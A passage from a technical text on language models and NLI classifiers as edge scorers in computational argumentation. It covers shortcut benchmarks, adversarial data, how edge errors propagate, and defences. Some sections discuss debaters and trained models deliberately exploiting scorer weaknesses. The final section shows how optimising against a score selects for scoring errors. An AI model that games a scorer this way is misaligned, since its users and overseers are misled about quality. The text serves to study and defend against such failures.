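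McCoy and colleagues used HANS to test four classifiers trained on MultiNLI, including BERT. All four were nearly always right on entailments, but their accuracy on non-entailments was mostly below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT got none of the pairs that swap subject and object right. Ordinary crowd workers were only 76% accurate on HANS, but they made about as many mistakes on entailments as on non-entailments.

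The training data did little to correct the overlap shortcut. MultiNLI has 2,158 training pairs where the shortcut gives the right label and only 261 where it fails. In 133 of those 261, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a classifier can label them correctly with a second shortcut based on negation.

People who disagree often reuse each other's words. "Passengers distract drivers more than phones do" is a reply to "Phones distract drivers more than passengers do", and a scorer that relies on word overlap would label it as support.

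Large language models initially had trouble with HANS as well. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports accuracy only slightly above chance with no examples in the prompt and much higher accuracy with several. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, found the same pattern with Llama 3.1 and Mistral models on HANS, SNLI, MultiNLI and ANLI. Even one example helped considerably, so a builder who prompts a base model for edge scores should include a few.

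### Negation

A 2018 stress test by Naik and colleagues adds a true but irrelevant clause containing a negation to the hypothesis. For the SNLI premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing", the hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport" would become "Some men are playing a sport and false is not true". The label should stay the same. Nie and colleagues found that RoBERTa's accuracy was about 91% on ordinary MultiNLI pairs and about 62% on this test.

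Recent language models still make mistakes with negation, at least when answering questions. For *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly and added a negation, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" The eight models repeated the original answer in 37% to 71% of cases. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. Some of these answers may be reasonable guesses at what the user meant, since hardly anyone asks for a city that is not a capital, so the failure rate for ordinary negated statements could well be lower.

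The open models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident in it. If edge scorers behave similarly, discarding low-confidence edges will not remove these errors. A scorer that misses a single "not" can mistake support for attack, or attack for support.

### Choosing the warrant of an argument

The test closest to argumentation concerns warrants. A warrant is the assumption, usually unstated, that lets a reason support a claim. In the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, a model reads a claim and a reason and chooses between two candidate warrants, one of which would lead to the opposite claim. For example:

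- **Claim**: Google is not a harmful monopoly.
- **Reason**: People can choose not to use Google.
- **Correct warrant**: Other search engines do not redirect to Google.
- **Alternative**: All other search engines redirect to Google.

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) reports that BERT's best run had 77% accuracy at choosing which of two warrants connects a reason to a claim, close to the 80% of people without training in the task. Niven and Kao were suspicious because the task requires knowledge that nobody had given the model. They found that "not" appeared in exactly one of the two warrants in 64% of the examples, and that choosing the warrant with "not" in those examples was right 61% of the time. When they gave BERT only the warrants, with no claim or reason, its best accuracy was still 71%.

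They then built a mirrored test set by adding a copy of each example with the claim negated, which makes the other warrant correct. When the claim is "Google is a harmful monopoly", the correct warrant is that all other search engines redirect to Google. A model that uses only the warrants picks the same one in the original and the copy, so it gets exactly one of them right and scores 50%. BERT averaged 50% on the mirrored set, and its best run reached 53%.

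Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. The mirrored result supports this well for the classifier they tested, but that classifier had only 1,210 training examples, so the result is little evidence of how a current language model would do. The warning against trusting high scores still applies, because BERT's 77% looked like near-human performance until the claims were reversed.

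### Examples written to fool a model

HANS tests shortcuts that its designers already suspected. For Adversarial NLI (ANLI), Nie and colleagues instead paid people to find whatever weaknesses they could. Each round worked as follows:

1. A worker received a short passage and a target label, and wrote a hypothesis that should have that label.
2. The worker saw the model's three probabilities. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 times in later ones.
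3. If the model was wrong, two other people checked the label, with a third if they disagreed.
4. The researchers trained a stronger model with the new examples and started another round.

One passage defines a melee weapon as any weapon for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons. This contradicts the hypothesis "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", but the model predicted entailment, perhaps because of the shared words.

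The first round targeted BERT and the next two targeted groups of RoBERTa models. At release in 2019, RoBERTa had these accuracies on the test sets, where guessing gives 33%:

| Training and input | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on SNLI and MultiNLI | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |
| Trained on SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER and ANLI | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
| The same data, hypothesis only | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% |

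Training on ANLI helped a lot. In rounds 2 and 3, however, the full RoBERTa model scored only about two points higher than a model that wasn't given the passage. ANLI therefore contains some shortcuts of its own, and RoBERTa had learned little beyond them that worked on those two harder rounds.

### Where current language models stand

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight language models in 2026 on both MultiNLI and ANLI, with the ANLI score averaged over the three rounds. They also removed every noun from the texts. The last two columns show how much of each model's accuracy above chance survived this:

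$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{perturbed}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c}$$

where $s$ is accuracy and $c$ is chance. GPT-4o, for example, fell from 81.5% to about 60.6% on MultiNLI after a correction for its preference for one answer, so it kept 56% of its advantage over guessing.

| Model | MultiNLI | ANLI | Kept without nouns, MultiNLI | Kept without nouns, ANLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8% | 56.1% | 72% | 24% |
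| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 51.4% | 68% | 14% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 61.6% | 70% | 19% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 55.6% | 47% | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 75.2% | 63% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 57.7% | 49% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 63.6% | 36% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 71.4% | 56% | 26% |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8% | 77.9% | 43% | 38% |

ANLI remains difficult for these models. Two of them, OLMo 3 7B and Muse Glimmer 30B, do worse on it than the 2019 RoBERTa model. But all except Grok 4.7 had to answer in one word without reasoning first, each task had a single prompt, and the list leaves out the most capable models of 2026. Grok's figures come from 400 pairs per task.

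An error on MultiNLI is also weaker evidence of a model's failure than an error on ANLI. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 MultiNLI pairs that Llama 3.1 405B had supposedly got wrong, and found room for interpretation in every one. In ANLI, a linguist found only 3% to 4% of the pairs ambiguous or debatable, so most errors there are probably real.

To test whether the models keep their MultiNLI accuracy when words are removed because they memorised the pairs, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis had two other language models write new pairs from Wikipedia text dated after 1 September 2026. Of these, 168 follow MultiNLI's instructions, and 148 avoid the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. With nouns removed, all eight tested models kept more of their accuracy on the MultiNLI-style pairs (50% to 75%) than on the pairs that avoid those cues (37% to 57%). All seven models that were also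 tested with only nouns and verbs, and so without words like "not" and "never", kept more of their accuracy on the pairs that avoid the cues. None of the models can have encountered the new pairs in training, so memorisation cannot explain the difference.

The same models labelled 93% to 98% of the intact cue-free pairs correctly, so they can evidently make the inference without the cues, though they also use them when the rest of the text doesn't help. The new pairs are easy, since the dataset includes only those where the volunteers' labels matched the intended one, so accuracy on contested arguments will be lower.

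Removing the nouns from MultiNLI pairs also led DeepSeek-V4-Pro to give 87% of them the same label, compared with 52% for intact text. Real debate posts are rarely that damaged, but a scorer that defaults to one label on fragments or heavy slang could fill part of an argument graph with identical edges.

### Judging the hypothesis by its truth

Language models are also more likely to answer "entailment" when their training leads them to label the hypothesis as true, whatever the premise. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) calls this attestation bias and tests for it by replacing the premise of an entailment pair with a random one. For example, "phone calls calm drivers in traffic jams" does not entail "alcohol slows reactions", though the second statement is true. The tested models wrongly answered "entailment" more often when they labeled the hypothesis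 as true. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) adds that the bias does harm only when the model does not also label the premise as true.

The bias can make a QBAF count credibility twice. If the scorer gives well-known truths more support from every other argument, their credibility enters the calculation through the edges as well as the base score. An unfamiliar but well-supported claim is at a disadvantage for the same reason.

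It isn't clear how strong this bias is in current models. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, six models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance on yes-or-no biomedical questions when the evidence was removed. The models could clearly answer many of the questions from what they had learned in training, but they had no evidence to use instead, so the result does not show that they would ignore evidence that contradicted their answers.

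*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compared the answers of 14 models on syllogisms with two sets of labels, one for whether the conclusion follows and one for whether it is believable. The answers matched validity 81.7% of the time and believability 56.2%, which is somewhat reassuring. A model that judges validity correctly should disagree with believability whenever the two labels differ, although the paper treats the lower figure as a weakness. The result may not carry over to debate posts, which lack the tidy form that marks a syllogism as a logic exercise.

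### Text from someone who gains from the score

Reported accuracies depend on where the test text comes from, and a contested debate differs from most tests in this respect.

RoBERTa was almost as accurate on MultiNLI genres it had not seen (90.7%) as on its training genres (91.0%). However, workers followed the same instructions for both, so the same shortcuts still worked. The hypothesis-only classifier of Gururangan and colleagues also lost less than two points on the new genres. These results are therefore weak evidence of how accurate RoBERTa would be on debates, where people write for their own purposes.

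Other tests consist of text selected because a model fails on it. BERT scored 0% on ANLI's first test set because the set contains only pairs that BERT got wrong. But only 18.3% of the hypotheses written in that round fooled BERT and passed the human checks. The test set shows that the weaknesses exist, while the 18.3% rate better indicates how easily people could find them. Neither figure estimates the error rate on posts written without the scorer in mind.

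Some writers in a ranked debate gain from a high score. ANLI's crowd workers are the closest comparison, because they saw the model's probabilities and earned a bonus for fooling it. In the third round, 8.6% of their hypotheses succeeded. If each attempt independently had that chance, the probability of at least one success in ten attempts would be $1 - 0.914^{10} \approx 59\%$. A debater may have more time than a crowd worker and doesn't need strangers to confirm the label. But the debater may not see the scores, opponents can answer the post, and one wrong edge may not change the ranking.

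The arguments in the *GRASP* debates came from language models that had nothing to gain from the judges' scores, so high agreement between the judges is no evidence that the rankings would withstand manipulation. Training a language model to raise the score would automate the search for weaknesses and allow far more attempts than a person could make.

### Defences and their costs

The most direct defence is to train on examples where the shortcut fails. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MultiNLI, about 8% of its size, and most of the classifiers then did very well on HANS. BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI stayed about the same (84.4% compared with 84.1%), but a simpler model that ignores word order fell from 72.4% to 66.0%. The improvement did not always extend to new sentence types. When the added data included passive sentences only as non-entailments, BERT scored 0% on passives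 that were entailments, apparently because it had replaced one shortcut with another.

Nie and colleagues replaced part of RoBERTa's ordinary training data with the same amount of ANLI data. This raised accuracy on ANLI's development sets from 45.1% to 72.6% in round 1 and from 27.1% to 42.0% in round 3, with almost no change on SNLI or MultiNLI. Adding ordinary data helped much less in *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026), where 600,000 extra pairs from MultiNLI and FEVER raised accuracy on ANLI by only 0.6 points. Adding ANLI also raised RoBERTa's score on a numerical reasoning test from 62.1% to 80.6%, but it barely changed the score on the negation test (61.9% to 62.2%). Adversarial data is slower to collect than ordinary data, at a median of two to three minutes per successful example before checking.

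Deleting the easy pairs from the training data takes less work but can backfire. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if a developer removes every contradiction containing "no", the word will appear mostly in entailments and neutral pairs, which creates a new shortcut. Deleting easy pairs also removes real inferences, such as the one from "dog" to "animal".

Debiased training keeps these pairs but reduces their influence. One version first trains a hypothesis-only classifier with probabilities $b_k$, then trains the main classifier, with probabilities $m_k$, on the combination

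$$p_k = \frac{m_k b_k}{\sum_j m_j b_j}$$

Suppose the main classifier starts with one third for each label, and the hypothesis-only classifier gives contradiction 0.9 and the other labels 0.05 each. If the pair is a contradiction, the derivative for the correct logit is $0.9 - 1 = -0.1$, compared with $-0.67$ in ordinary training. The main classifier therefore learns little from a pair that the hypothesis-only classifier already labels correctly. If the pair is neutral, the derivative is $-0.95$, and the main classifier learns more than usual. After training, the developer uses only $m$. The method handles only shortcuts that the hypothesis-only classifier captured, and it also reduces what the main classifier learns from legitimate clues such as "animal".

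Combining several models helps only if they make different mistakes. In ANLI's second and third rounds, workers tried to fool a model picked at random for each attempt from a group of RoBERTa models with different random seeds. They still found weaknesses that the whole group shared, and RoBERTa scored about 20% on the resulting test sets, well below chance. BERT, which the third round did not target, scored 33.4% on that round's test set, which is about chance, so using it instead of RoBERTa would only have replaced systematic errors with guesses. A group of different language models may not be much harder to fool, since all eight in Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's test relied on the same kind of cue. Each extra model also adds another full round of scoring.

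A builder can also check the scorer on the debate itself by scoring each argument against premises from unrelated debates. Almost all the results should be neutral. If an argument keeps getting entailment or contradiction, its wording or familiarity is affecting the scores, and the builder can subtract its average score on the unrelated premises from its other scores. With 20 unrelated premises for each of 40 arguments, this takes 800 scores on top of the usual 1,560. Another check, based on the mirrored dataset, is to negate the main claim and score the arguments against it again. Most supports should become attacks, and any argument that supports both versions needs a human reader.

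## How a wrong edge changes the outcome

Only some scoring errors change whether an argument is accepted, so an edge scorer's accuracy is only a rough guide to the accuracy of the final result. In a 2012 study by Cabrio and Villata, the system labeled 67% of the test pairs correctly, and 75% of the arguments in the resulting graphs had the correct acceptance status.

### Edge accuracy and acceptance accuracy

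The edge scorer was EDITS, an open-source program that assigns a higher probability of entailment to more similar texts. Cabrio and Villata trained it on 100 pairs from nine Debatepedia debates and tested it on 100 pairs from ten others, including the phone debate. Each set had 55 entailments and 45 contradictions. A simpler program based on word overlap got 62% of the test pairs right, and always answering "entailment" would have got 55% right.

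They then built two graphs for each debate, one from the correct labels and one from EDITS's labels, and compared the accepted arguments. Precision was 0.74, recall was 0.76 and accuracy was 0.75, which implies that about half of the arguments are accepted in the correct graphs. Accepting every argument would have been right only about half the time, so the graphs built from EDITS's labels did carry useful information.

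The test has only 110 arguments and 100 pairs, so each percentage has a standard error of four or five points, and the gap between 67% and 75% could well be due to chance. The 75% is also an average over all arguments, and only ten of the 110 are the main claims that users probably care about most.

EDITS had no neutral label and was given only related pairs, so every error turned a support into an attack or vice versa. The test therefore doesn't measure the damage from false edges between unrelated arguments.

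Acceptance can be more accurate than the edges because some edges don't affect the outcome under Dung's rule. An attack from a rejected argument has no effect, so missing it doesn't change which arguments are accepted. An argument with two accepted attackers stays rejected even if the scorer misses one of the attacks. Two errors can also cancel each other out.

Scoring errors change the outcome much less often for claims the rule should reject than for claims it should accept. Suppose a scorer without a neutral label classifies each pair correctly with a probability of 0.67, independently of the others. If three unattacked arguments attack a claim, the system correctly rejects the claim unless the scorer misclassifies all three pairs, so it is right $1 - 0.33^3 \approx 96\%$ of the time. If three unattacked arguments support a claim and none attack it, a single false attack is enough to reject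 the claim, so the scorer has to classify all three pairs correctly, which happens only $0.67^3 \approx 30\%$ of the time.

### Six errors in the phone debate

A scorer can miss any of the three edges in the phone debate or give it the wrong sign, which makes six possible single-edge errors. The table shows what each does under Dung's rule, the h-categoriser and DF-QuAD with base scores of 0.5. It uses the simple reading of support, without the mediated attacks that Cabrio and Villata considered in their experiments.

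| Error | Accepted arguments | h-categoriser, A1 and A3 | DF-QuAD, A1 and A3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | A1, A2, A4 | 0.67 and 0.50 | 0.625 and 0.25 |
| A4's attack on A3 missing | A2, A3, A4 | 0.50 and 1.00 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| A4's attack on A3 read as support | A2, A3, A4 | 0.50 and 1.00 | 0.375 and 0.75 |
| A2's support for A1 missing | A1, A2, A4 | 0.67 and 0.50 | 0.375 and 0.25 |
| A2's support for A1 read as attack | A2, A4 | 0.40 and 0.50 | 0.19 and 0.25 |
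| A3's attack on A1 missing | A1, A2, A4 | 1.00 and 0.50 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| A3's attack on A1 read as support | A1, A2, A4 | 1.00 and 0.50 | 0.81 and 0.25 |

If the model misses A4's attack on A3, then under Dung's rule A3 is accepted and A1, the claim that phones are a public hazard, is rejected, just as if nobody had posted A4. Missing A2's support for A1 doesn't change the outcome. But if the model labels that support as an attack, A1 is rejected, because nothing attacks A2.

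The three sign errors give wrong statuses to two, one and none of the four arguments respectively, an average of 25%. So a scorer that gets one of this graph's three edges wrong has an edge accuracy of 67% and an average acceptance accuracy of 75%. These figures match the measured ones exactly only by coincidence, but the example shows how acceptance accuracy can be modestly higher than edge accuracy.

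These errors can still change a ranking under gradual semantics. Under the h-categoriser, omitting A4's attack lowers A1 only from 0.67 to 0.5, but it also raises A3 to 1, so A3 outranks the claim it attacks. Some errors that have no effect under Dung's rule also change DF-QuAD scores. Omitting A2's support lowers A1 from 0.625 to 0.375, which would change the answer in a system that predicts "true" at 0.5 or above.

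### How far an error travels

Small errors in the weights are easier to study with derivatives. Let $w_{31}$ be the weight of A3's attack on A1 and $w_{43}$ the weight of A4's attack on A3. Under the h-categoriser,

$$s_3 = \frac{1}{1 + w_{43}}, \qquad s_1 = \frac{1}{1 + w_{31} s_3}$$

With both weights at 1, $s_3 = 1/2$ and $s_1 = 2/3$. The sensitivities of A1's strength are

$$\frac{\partial s_1}{\partial w_{31}} = -s_3 s_1^2 = -\frac{2}{9} \approx -0.22, \qquad \frac{\partial s_1}{\partial w_{43}} = w_{31} s_1^2 s_3^2 = \frac{1}{9} \approx 0.11$$

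If the scorer rates A3's attack 0.1 too low, A1's strength rises by about 0.022. The same error on A4's attack lowers it by about 0.011. (These figures hold only for small errors. Removing A3's attack completely raises A1 by 0.33, half as much again as the derivative suggests.)

Under the h-categoriser, strengths in a long chain of attacks with weights of 1 settle near 0.62, and sensitivity to an error falls to about 38% of its previous value with each further step back along the chain. Distant errors therefore have little effect. Under Dung's rule, however, if each of ten arguments in a chain attacks the next, losing the first attack reverses the status of the other nine arguments.

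GRASP is more sensitive to the rebuttal than the h-categoriser is, because it counts the defence twice. At GRASP's main setting of $\beta = 0.6$, the sensitivity of A1's score to $w_{43}$ is 0.58, about five times the h-categoriser's. The score's sensitivity to the direct attack $w_{31}$ is $+0.04$, so overrating this attack slightly raises A1's score.

### Many small errors

A false attack needn't be strong if there are many of them. DF-QuAD combines 20 false attackers with a strength of 0.1 each into

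$$v_a = 1 - (1 - 0.1)^{20} \approx 0.88$$

DF-QuAD has no edge weights, so a false edge counts with the attacker's full strength. If a claim has a base score of 0.5 and no supporters, three false attackers with a strength of 0.5 each lower its score to 0.06. Twenty attackers with a strength of 0.1 each lower it by about the same amount.

The attack scores that Misra and colleagues collected on iDebate could cause the same problem. On a page with about 25 arguments, the true counterpoint, which a human editor chose as the direct answer, supplies only about 8% of the total attack score aimed at a typical point. If every argument on such a page faced the same total attack of about 9.7, the h-categoriser would give each a strength of 0.27. Deleting the true counterpoint's attack on one point would raise that point's strength only to about 0.29. The ranking might therefore hardly change if a scorer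 missed the true counterpoint.

Random errors in the other scores can have a bigger effect. If each of the 23 other scores has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2, the error in their total has a standard deviation of $0.2\sqrt{23} \approx 0.96$, which is more than the true counterpoint's average score of 0.756.

Discarding scores below 0.2 would probably leave most of the total in place, because the average score outside the true pairs is 0.382.

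### Errors that do not average out

A simple model shows why adding up many scores reduces random errors but not shared ones. Write the error in argument $i$'s attack score on argument $j$ as

$$e_{ij} = b_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $b_j$ is the same for every attacker of $j$ and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Over $n$ attackers, the shared part of the total error is $n b_j$, while the noise typically contributes about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. In the earlier example of a word that adds 0.1 to the score from each of 39 attackers, the shared part is 3.9, while noise with $\sigma = 0.2$ contributes only about 1.25. More attackers make the shared part more dominant.

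If the scorer adds the same 0.1 to the score of every pair in the debate, the total attack on each argument rises equally, so the arguments keep the same order by total attack, though all their strengths fall. The order can change when the shared error differs between arguments, for example when it comes from a word that only one claim contains.

Comparing several judges doesn't expose an error they all make, so their agreement can make the scores look more accurate than they are. Suppose a judge's average attack score for an argument is the sum of the true attack, a bias all judges share, and the judge's own noise, and that these three parts are independent and have equal variance. Two judges' scores then have a correlation of 0.67, and each has a correlation of 0.58 with the truth. If averaging over many pairs cuts the variance of the noise to a twentieth, the correlation between judges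 rises to 0.98, but the correlation with the truth rises only to 0.70.

In Misra and colleagues' GRASP study, the correlation between two judges' attack scores was between 0.55 and 0.95 for most pairs, and pairs with more similar scores tended to produce more similar rankings. The judges could agree because they detect the same real attacks, because they share habits, or both. Misra and colleagues warn that biased or noisy scorers may introduce errors into the rankings.

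High correlation between judges also doesn't guarantee similar graphs. Two judges can rank the attacks in much the same way but disagree about how many are strong enough to count, so applying one fixed cut-off to both would produce quite different graphs. In the debate on technology monopolies, some judges gave a positive attack score to 95% to 98% of the ordered pairs, and others to only 50% to 65%.

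### Putting probabilities on the edges

Thresholds discard information about doubtful edges. Probabilistic argumentation keeps it by treating the graph itself as uncertain. In its simplest form, the calculation has two steps:

1. List every graph that the uncertain edges could form, and compute the probability of each.
2. Apply the acceptance semantics to each graph, and add up the probabilities of the graphs that accept the argument.

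Suppose the probability that A3 attacks A1 is 0.9 and the probability that A4 attacks A3 is 0.7. If the two are independent, there are four possible graphs:

| A3 attacks A1 | A4 attacks A3 | Probability | A1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | 0.63 | Accepted |
| Yes | No | 0.27 | Rejected |
| No | Yes | 0.07 | Accepted |
| No | No | 0.03 | Accepted |

A1 is accepted with probability 0.73. A builder who drew every edge with a probability above 0.5 would accept A1, with no sign that the result depends on a doubtful edge.

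The number of graphs doubles with each uncertain edge, so 20 edges give about a million. Instead of checking every graph, a program can draw graphs at random and count those in which the argument is accepted. With 1,000 draws, the estimate for A1 would have a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points.

The bigger difficulty is getting the right probabilities. The calculation requires the probability that each attack exists, which is not what an NLI classifier's contradiction probability estimates. It also requires information about how errors depend on each other. Suppose a claim has 20 possible attackers, each with a 5% chance of being a real one, and nothing attacks them. If the chances are independent, the claim is accepted with probability $0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$. If the attacks are either all real or all absent, the probability is 95%. Because a scorer's biases affect many edges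 at once, the true probability lies somewhere between such extremes, and the individual edge probabilities aren't enough to determine where.

### Debating only the uncertain pairs

Another remedy is to spend more computation on the edges about which the scorer is unsure. Baba and Chudziak (2026), in *From Argument Components to Graphs*, tested this on 80 persuasive essays with 2,407 ordered pairs of statements. Each pair has the label support, attack or none. Their system works as follows:

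1. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the paragraph and estimates a probability for each label.
2. If the highest probability is above a threshold, the system accepts that label.
3. Otherwise, two copies of the model argue for the two most probable labels over two rounds.
4. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads the debate and picks a label. Its instructions tell it to choose "none" if neither side has good grounds for a relation.

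The scores are macro F1, averaged over the three labels, and F1 for attacks alone.

| Threshold for skipping the debate | Pairs debated | Macro F1 | F1 for attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No debates | 0 | 0.562 | 0.383 |
| 0.60 | 286 (12%) | 0.583 | 0.425 |
| 0.70 | 332 (14%) | 0.585 | 0.427 |
| 0.75 | 1,160 (48%) | 0.571 | 0.374 |
| All pairs debated | 2,407 (100%) | 0.561 | 0.378 |

At the 0.70 threshold, debates corrected 84 labels and made 48 correct ones wrong. Debating every pair corrected 249 and made 236 wrong, so the new errors offset nearly all the corrections. Baba and Chudziak attribute this to debaters who have to defend an unlikely label and can mislead the judge by inventing a plausible case for it.

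The best result is only slightly better than the 0.578 that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached without debate. Baba and Chudziak did not test the difference for statistical significance, and they chose the threshold using results on the same test pairs. The F1 for attacks is based on only 42 examples. Some of the gain may also come from the stronger model and not from the debate. Having Gemini 2.5 Pro label the 332 uncertain pairs directly would help test this.

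Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.75 more than triples the number of debates, apparently because the first model gives about a third of all pairs a probability in that range. Anyone who switches models would need to choose the threshold again.

Confidence gating also ignores whether an edge affects the verdict. The system might debate an uncertain edge that has no effect and accept a slightly less uncertain one that decides the verdict.

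### Checking the finished graph

A builder could ask a language model to review the whole graph before using it. The same two researchers, Bąba and Chudziak, compared such a reviewer with an ordinary program in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026). They started from 112 short texts with human-annotated argument graphs of three to ten nodes, and made 404 copies with one defect each. The reviewer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, examined every graph three times.

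| Defect | Copies | Reviewer found it in at least one of three runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Required field removed | 111 | 96% |
| Two items with the same identifier | 111 | 100% |
| Edge to a statement that does not exist | 112 | 100% |
| Cycle of supports | 70 | 97% |

The reviewer also objected to 11 of the 112 correct graphs (9.8%), and its verdict on 6.2% of them changed between identical runs. It raised more objections when a graph contained an exception that blocks an argument, sometimes because it mistook the exception for a support. The program found every defect, as its rules were designed to, and raised no false objections. It took about a millisecond per graph, compared with nearly three seconds for the reviewer.

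So a program should check the graph's form, but none of these defects is the kind of wrong edge that affects the phone debate. A graph that records A2's support as an attack has valid fields, valid identifiers and no cycles, so it would pass these checks. The experiment doesn't show whether the reviewer would notice the wrong label.

Bąba and Chudziak propose, but have not built, a further check in which a solver computes the grounded extension and flags any graph whose main claim comes out defeated or undecided. This would catch the missing attack of A4 on A3, since that error causes A1 to be rejected. The check makes sense for an essay, whose author presumably means to defend the main claim. In a debate, the main claim may deserve rejection, and repairing every graph in which it is rejected would bias the results in its favour.

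### Finding the edges that decide the verdict

It is also possible to measure how much each edge matters and check the important ones by hand. Jin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ARGORA*, do the first part by deleting one edge at a time. Their system has several language models answer a question, builds a tree of supports and attacks under each answer, and picks the answer with the highest strength. The effect of the edge from argument $x$ on answer $m$ is

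$$\Delta(x; m) = \sigma(m) - \sigma^{\ominus x}(m)$$

where $\sigma(m)$ is the answer's strength and $\sigma^{\ominus x}(m)$ is its strength after the deletion. If deleting an edge makes a different answer win, the edge is winner-critical.

In the phone debate, the effects on A1's DF-QuAD strength are 0.25 for A2's support, $-0.125$ for A3's attack on A1 and 0.125 for A4's attack on A3. These effects add up to 0.25, but the three edges together raise A1 only 0.125 above its base score. The effects therefore measure how much A1 depends on each edge, but they do not divide its final strength into separate contributions.

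A verdict with no winner-critical edge, which Jin and colleagues suggest is robust, survives any single deletion but can still rest on many small errors. If 20 false attackers, each with a strength of 0.1, lower a claim from 0.5 to 0.06, deleting any one of them raises it only to 0.07. The deletion test also covers only edges in the graph, so it cannot reveal a missing attack. A builder could extend it by adding absent edges, reversing signs, and deleting groups of edges that are likely to share an error.

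Near-duplicate arguments cause a similar problem by pushing strengths towards their limits. To prevent this, ARGORA leaves out new arguments whose embeddings are too similar to those already in the tree. But a statement and its denial can have similar embeddings, so the filter may occasionally remove a real rebuttal.

Jin and colleagues also measured whether the graphs improve answers. They compared the top answer by base score with the top answer after DF-QuAD had processed the supports and attacks. The table shows how many answers changed from wrong to correct and how many changed from correct to wrong.

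| Questions | GPT-4o-mini, corrected and spoiled | GPT-5-mini, corrected and spoiled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro, many subjects | 20 and 11 | 18 and 16 |
| MedQA, medicine | 14 and 5 | Not tested |
| TruthfulQA, misconceptions | 8 and 4 | Not tested |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate science | 12 and 10 | 9 and 14 |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 14 and 7 | 15 and 9 |
| MuSR, object placement | 7 and 11 | 16 and 10 |
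| MuSR, team allocation | 9 and 8 | 17 and 3 |

With GPT-4o-mini, the graphs corrected 84 wrong answers and made 56 correct answers wrong across 2,454 questions. That is better than chance overall, but adds about one correct answer per 90 questions. The result varies by task, and with GPT-5-mini the graphs made the science answers worse. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-5-mini with ARGORA scored 79.8%, while a majority vote over separate answers scored 82.1%.

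ARGORA can also use its deletion test to correct its own answer. A language model acting as judge scores the answers without seeing the graph. If the judge's top-scoring answer differs from ARGORA's and its confidence is high enough, ARGORA looks for a single edge whose deletion would make the judge's answer win. With DF-QuAD and GPT-4o-mini, this changed the number of correct answers by at most two on any benchmark. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their methods offer no guarantee when all the models make the same factual error.

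These experiments do not insert known errors into the edges, so they don't show how many wrong edges the deletion test would find. The test does give a useful order for human checks when combined with an estimate of each edge's chance of being wrong. In the phone debate, suppose that chance is 5% for A2's support, 10% for A3's attack and 30% for A4's attack. Multiplying each chance by the size of that edge's effect on A1 gives 0.0125, 0.0125 and 0.0375. A reviewer with time to check one edge should check A4's attack on A3, even though A2's support has twice the effect on A1.

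## When the score becomes the objective

An edge scorer can be accurate on ordinary text and still be wrong about much of the text it scores highest. This matters when a developer uses the score to pick or produce text, which can be done in three ways. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes several candidates and a program keeps the one with the highest score. In a guided search, the program scores answers along the way and uses its remaining attempts on the branches that score well. In training, the score is the reward used to update the language model.

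Best-of-n selection can exploit only the scoring errors that occur among the candidates, but training on the score can turn an error found in one text in a thousand into a frequent one.

### Why selection favours errors

Suppose a candidate's score is $S = Q + E$, where $Q$ is its quality and $E$ is the scoring error. Assume that both are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and that they are independent. The score then has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. The highest of 100 independent normal draws lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is

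$$2.51 \times \sqrt{2}\,\sigma \approx 3.5\,\sigma$$

Quality and error contribute to the score in exactly the same way, so a high score is equally good evidence of either:

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S] = \mathbb{E}[E \mid S] = S/2$$

The winner is therefore about $1.8\sigma$ better than an average candidate, and the other $1.8\sigma$ of its score is error. A perfect scorer would have found a candidate $2.5\sigma$ above average, so selecting with the noisy scorer gets about 71% of the possible improvement. But anyone who takes the winner's score as its quality will overestimate the improvement by a factor of two.

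When quality and error have different variances, quality makes up a share $\sigma_Q^2 / (\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_E^2)$ of the winner's score. If the candidates are nearly equally good, as ten paraphrases of one answer would be, the choice depends almost entirely on error.

Adding candidates never makes the winner worse in this model, but it can if some errors are much larger than the rest. Suppose 1% of candidates contain a phrase that raises the score by $10\sigma$ but is unrelated to quality. The table shows the winner's expected quality in units of $\sigma$.

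| Candidates | Normal errors only | With the phrase in 1% of candidates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.1 |

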